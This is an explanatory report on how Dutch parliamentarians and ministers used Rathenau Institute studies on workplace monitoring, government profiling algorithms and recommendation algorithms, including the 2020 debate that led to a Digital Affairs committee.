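When the House debated the report on 30 September 2020, the skipped check became a problem for the committee. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering*, Martin Bosma (PVV) asked who would decide when two committees claimed the same subject. He asked whether the defence committee would lose its work on digital warfare, or the health committee its work on the coronavirus app, and saw no one to settle such disputes. Harry van der Molen (CDA) replied that the European Affairs committee had not taken over every European subject. Bosma answered that European matters are easy to recognise, whereas nearly everything a ministry does involves computers.

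Verhoeven, replying for the committee, said that European Affairs had in fact had disputes, including over the European budget, farm policy and privacy law. He admitted that there was no clear dividing line for digital subjects and that members would have to settle it among themselves. His answer was honest, but it weakened European Affairs as a precedent. Members could have learned from an evaluation of European Affairs how such disputes usually end.

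Buitenweg said the committee had looked at Germany and found a committee without much power unattractive. Verhoeven added that a minister for digital affairs would be a logical choice, although the committee had no say in forming a cabinet. Both answers fit the study's diagnosis and are the best evidence that the institute's work affected the committee's thinking.

Bosma also doubted that the research had mattered. As a member of the Presidium, he had seen colleagues lobby for a permanent committee. He said the Presidium refused, and that the same people then joined a temporary committee that recommended one. Buitenweg replied that they had long discussed what form it should take. The dates partly support Bosma, since the Presidium was already considering a committee on digitalization in February 2019, before any of the research. The study probably did more to shape the new committee's position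 in the House than to persuade members that they needed one.

He mocked the Rathenau Institute for counting how often members had used the word "digitalization", but Radboud University had done the counting. The mistake is relevant to questions of credit because it shows that even a member who had read the report closely enough to make fun of it could confuse the institute's work with someone else's. Nobody in the debate mentioned Kool.

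At the end, Van der Molen and four other members proposed a motion, *Motie van het lid Van der Molen c.s* (Van der Molen, Bromet and colleagues, 2020). The members asked the House to adopt the recommendations and declare its firm intention to set up a Digital Affairs committee after the next election. The vote was due the following Tuesday, and the new committee started in 2021.

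## What did the House and the government do with the research?

Members of the House mostly used the institute's research to question the government. Ministers usually accepted the findings, but they answered many of the proposals by pointing to existing law or plans they already had. The best-documented example is a study of digital monitoring at work, which Kool wrote with two co-authors.

A committee can request a study without agreeing to anything in it, and a member who cites one speaks for at most one party. An adopted motion has majority support, but policy changes only if the government acts on it.

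### Monitoring at work: the request and the study

On 28 May 2019 the House's social affairs committee decided to ask for a study of digitalization and the quality of work. The research proposal, included in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van het Presidium* (2019), came from the institute itself and drew on Kool's earlier work. It used an idea from *Opwaarderen*, a cycle in which an organisation measures something, analyses the data and applies the result. A postal company, for example, measures how long delivery rounds take, calculates the most efficient routes, and imposes fixed routes and times on its workers. The proposal also cited two publications on work in a "robot society" that Kool and Rinie van Est produced in 2015.

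The study would cost the House nothing. The institute required only that the committee's members agree on the request and the design, so the question had support beyond a single party.

The study behind *Valued at work* (Das, de Jong and Kool, 2020), the English edition of *Werken op waarde geschat*, was due to finish in early November 2019 and to include case studies of three companies. It took until March 2020, and the published version has no chapter of case studies. It relied on literature, legal analysis, and interviews with technology vendors, employers, academics, trade unions, an employers' association and a gig platform. Several organisations told the researchers that they were working on monitoring but did not want to take part, which may be why the case studies were dropped. Without them, the study is better evidence of what the tools can do than of how Dutch employers use them.

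Djurre Das, Roos de Jong and Kool, assisted by Joost Gerritsen, sorted the tools by purpose:

- Planning and hiring: software can assess a video job interview on facial expression, language and intonation, and turn the result into a suitability score.
- Managing and instructing: smart cameras can check whether a pizza chef has used the right toppings.
- Support and development: apps can advise workers on their health or workload, and other software scans emails to estimate how engaged staff are.

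The researchers found little evidence that some of these hiring tools work. Some vendors inferred personality from facial expressions or competencies from DNA, and people in the field warned employers about "cowboys" in the market. Software modelled on an employer's most successful staff also favours applicants who resemble those staff, much like the software discussed in the Senate. The researchers thought that AI could reduce discrimination in hiring, but that the risk often remains.

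Even an accurate tool can do harm, because people adapt to whatever their employer measures. A call centre that counts calls may end up with stressed staff and dissatisfied customers. An app that teaches workers to cope with pressure gradually shifts responsibility for that pressure from the organisation to them. Some valuable work, such as quietly helping a colleague perform well, also produces little data.

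Das and colleagues concluded that whether monitoring is harmful depends on the tool and on how an organisation uses it. They wanted employers, unions, platforms, workers and vendors to discuss what use of data is appropriate and to be cautious with sensitive data and automated decisions, but they did not ask for a ban. They also wanted employers to ask, before using a tool, whether the intrusion is in proportion to the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would do.

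They also wanted quality requirements for the tools, especially in recruitment. In February 2020 the Dutch network of personnel managers (NVP) had introduced a code requiring recruitment algorithms to be validated and transparent, but had not specified how, or who would check. Lastly, they proposed active enforcement by the data protection authority and the labour inspectorate, which could jointly clarify what health data an employer may use.

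### Monitoring at work: the political response

The committee sent the study to the House on 8 April 2020 with a two-paragraph covering letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de vaste commissie voor Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). The committee wrote that the study would add to its shared knowledge of the changing labour market, and took no position on the proposals.

On 5 November 2020 the researchers explained their findings at a public technical briefing. The committee's closing report on the labour market, *De veranderende arbeidsmarkt* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), mentions the briefing but does not name the researchers. Kool was one of three authors, so she may well have been there.

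Six days later Bart van Kent, a member for the Socialist Party (SP), raised the study in a debate on health and safety at work. He was a minute over his speaking time, and the chair told him to be very brief. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020), he called it a very important report and asked for an extensive response that members could use in later debates on the labour market. The request was not a motion, and he did not ask the government to adopt any of the proposals.

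State Secretary Bas van 't Wout had promised to tell the House when it could expect a response. On 18 December, he wrote in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (van 't Wout, 2020) that he would try to respond before the summer. He wrote that the subject was broad and that urgent work, much of it related to the coronavirus, was taking all his ministry's attention.

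The pandemic also made the subject more pressing. In April 2021 the public broadcaster NOS reported that employers were buying more "peeping equipment" to watch people working from home. Members of four parties put written questions to the government. Van Kent asked when the response would come and what the minister thought of the conclusion that monitoring tools can harm workers. A footnote to his question names Das, De Jong and Kool.

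The exchange between Van Kent and Koolmees (2021) in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* also covered enforcement. Social affairs minister Wouter Koolmees answered that the data protection authority had received fourteen complaints about digital monitoring between January and 1 December 2020. It had dealt with three and had spoken to one employer about a possible violation. He had no overview of the monitoring software that ministries and government agencies used themselves.

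Koolmees sent the promised response on 21 June 2021, more than fourteen months after the study reached the House. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2021), he recognised the problems and agreed that the tools can harm workers and applicants. His answers to the proposals were more mixed:

| What the researchers wanted | What Koolmees answered |
|---|---|
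| A broad discussion of data at work | He agreed. His ministry would talk to employers and workers as part of its long-term plan for health and safety at work |
| Quality requirements for the tools | Employers' and workers' organisations could consider whether they needed further guidance or codes of conduct |
| Clarity about health data | No law obliges employers to process such data to promote a healthy lifestyle. They may give someone a smartwatch to use as they wish |
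| More attention to workload | Employers already had to assess and limit it. The labour inspectorate would take the study into account in its risk analyses |
| Fair selection procedures, also with AI | A bill on equal opportunities in recruitment would cover this |

He concluded that the legal framework was already sufficient, but it relied partly on the recruitment bill, which had not yet passed. The bill would have made employers check, as far as they reasonably could, that an automated system did not discriminate. It had reached the House only in December 2020 and was declared controversial after the cabinet resigned, which meant that it had to wait.

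The conclusion also missed part of the researchers' point. They had mainly argued that employers did not know how to apply general privacy principles at work, that works councils carried a heavy burden, and that supervision needed to be more active. A list of the laws in force does not address these problems. People can complain only about monitoring they know of, so the small number of complaints does not show that the problem was limited.

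Koolmees gave employers some of the clarity on health data that the researchers had asked for. He also promised to develop a view on the use of monitoring tools, including wearable devices. His letter did not change any rules. The Tweede Kamer (2021) put the letter on the agenda of a committee debate.

The institute returned to the subject for a public meeting on the future of work, which the social affairs committee held on 8 October 2021. The guest list, the Tweede Kamer's *Hoe werk blijft veranderen* (2021), names Das as the institute's speaker. The accompanying paper, the Rathenau Instituut's *Afspraken nodig over de inzet van data en monitoringstechnologie op de werkvloer* (2021), has no named author, though its reading list includes a newspaper article that Kool and Jurriën Hamer had published ten days earlier.

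In it, the institute asked the government, employers and unions to agree on four points: restraint with sensitive personal data, clarity about how health and safety duties relate to privacy law, quality requirements for tools, and active supervision. All four had been in the 2020 study, and the institute repeated them less than four months after the minister had called the law sufficient. It also asked members to look beyond what the law permits and consider how far, if at all, they wanted data and algorithms to rationalise work.

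The committee closed its programme in January 2022. Its closing report accurately summarised the study, including the warning that digital tools do not capture what cannot be measured, such as the value of contact between colleagues. The committee did not adopt the study's proposals. Kool's older work had a clearer role in the programme. One of the committee's research questions was whether robotics had changed since the institute's 2015 study, which Van Est and Kool edited. The committee also used a 2018 study by Freese, Dekker, Kool and Van Est to argue that staff should help design new work processes, because imposing technology from above creates resistance.

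Kool and Das later returned to the subject with researchers from TNO, Kool's former employer. *Your Own Rhythm or the Algorithm?* (Das, Zoomer and colleagues, 2024) explores how ordinary companies are adopting algorithms that direct workers, a practice best known from delivery and taxi platforms.

### Government algorithms

The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties requested the second study, *Algoritmes afwegen* ("Weighing algorithms") (Hamer, Lemmens and Kool, 2022). The May 2022 study examined how public agencies can protect human rights when they use algorithms to profile people.

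A profiling algorithm sorts people into groups to predict their behaviour. An agency may use one to identify which unemployed people it can help into work fastest, or which benefit recipients it should check for fraud. The researchers spoke to staff at the agencies for employee insurance (UWV), fines (CJIB), and state pensions and child benefit (SVB), and consulted outside experts. Many agencies were still running pilots, so there was time to set conditions before profiling became common.

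On 17 May 2022, the Rathenau Instituut sent House members a summary, *Algoritmes afwegen*, with seven recommendations. Most were for the agencies, which the institute said should decide which of their staff answer for which legal and ethical questions, train their developers, show how they test for bias, and set up panels of citizens. It also said they should consider a "zero option" of not using profiling at all. It recommended that lawmakers clarify how well an agency must be able to explain an algorithm that helps officials make decisions.

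The state secretary for digitalization, Alexandra van Huffelen, responded on 7 October 2022. She said she appreciated the study and described further measures, including a national register of government algorithms and a single framework to replace the scattered guidance for agencies. Her response came closer to the study's recommendations than Koolmees's had to those on monitoring at work. But the idea of a register did not come from Hamer, Lemmens and Kool, who had advised speeding it up.

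Members were due to discuss her response on 14 November 2022, in a debate on the budget for digital policy. For that debate, the Rathenau Instituut sent them another message, *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022). It warned that politicians expected zero discrimination from the agencies, which the agencies could not guarantee.

The Rathenau Instituut made the same point before a debate of the Digital Affairs committee on 15 February 2023. Its *Data-ethiek* (2023) has no named author but relies heavily on the study by Hamer, Lemmens and Kool. Part of the difficulty is defining fairness. One test for bias checks whether a group is over-represented among the people an algorithm selects. Another accounts for differences between groups to equalise the chance of selection. The choice between them is political, so the institute wanted agencies to tell House members which test they use.

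Its main request was that agencies publish their impact assessments, in which they examine an algorithm's risks to human rights. Members could then judge whether an agency had weighed its options properly. The institute had found that such assessments did not always include everything needed for that. Members should therefore check that they cover the cost of controls such as hiring data scientists, the alternatives, and evidence that the system performs well.

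When the institute asked for publication, it acknowledged in a footnote that a motion by the members Bouchallikh (GroenLinks) and Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) had already called for it. The House had also recently adopted a motion by Stephan van Baarle (DENK) asking the government to find out how official decisions could always state whether they rest on an algorithm or a risk profile. The institute welcomed this and wanted the government to go further and explain how the algorithm works.

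In the debate, Bouchallikh said the institute was right to ask when the government should use algorithms at all. She wanted officials to consider the alternatives again each time, and asked Van Huffelen whether she agreed and how the government tested this (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). Her request is close to the zero option and is the clearest sign that the research reached the debate. Neither the study nor the government's response was among the ten documents on the agenda.

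Bouchallikh also said that the government had not carried out a single human rights assessment, although the House had called for them to be mandatory and Van Huffelen had confirmed that they should be. The institute had described shortcomings in existing assessments, so she and the institute probably meant different kinds of assessment. By Bouchallikh's count, central government had entered fewer than 30 algorithms in the register, while the Court of Audit knew of at least 86.

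Other members pressed Van Huffelen on points she had already admitted. Van Baarle recalled that a few months earlier she could not say how many self-learning algorithms the government used and had acknowledged that there was no uniform framework for assessing them. He asked what her review of discrimination in algorithms was worth if nobody knew which algorithms existed.

Slootweg, of the CDA, found that many entries in the register did not clearly describe what the algorithm was for. He asked whether lawmakers should first set standards in law for a supervisor to enforce.

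### Generative AI and recommendation algorithms

In December 2023, the institute published a scan of generative AI, which produces text and images. The government presented its own vision of generative AI the following month. The timing made the scan useful to members who questioned the government about that vision, but it is not evidence that they used it.

The study of recommendation algorithms and election interference is more clearly linked to the House, which requested it on 30 September 2025. In June 2026 the institute argued for changing such algorithms instead of imposing the ban planned in the coalition agreement. It was advising against a plan the governing parties had already committed to, whereas in earlier proposals it had mostly asked ministers to do more of what they were already doing.

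There is a good case for a ban, because it does not depend on platforms redesigning systems they profit from. Mariëtte van Huijstee had told members in 2022 that platforms would not do so voluntarily. Regulators would also need inside information to judge whether a redesigned algorithm was any better. However, a redesign can reduce the spread of harmful posts and still leave people the recommendations they find useful. The study cannot settle the choice, because it does not measure effects on how people vote.
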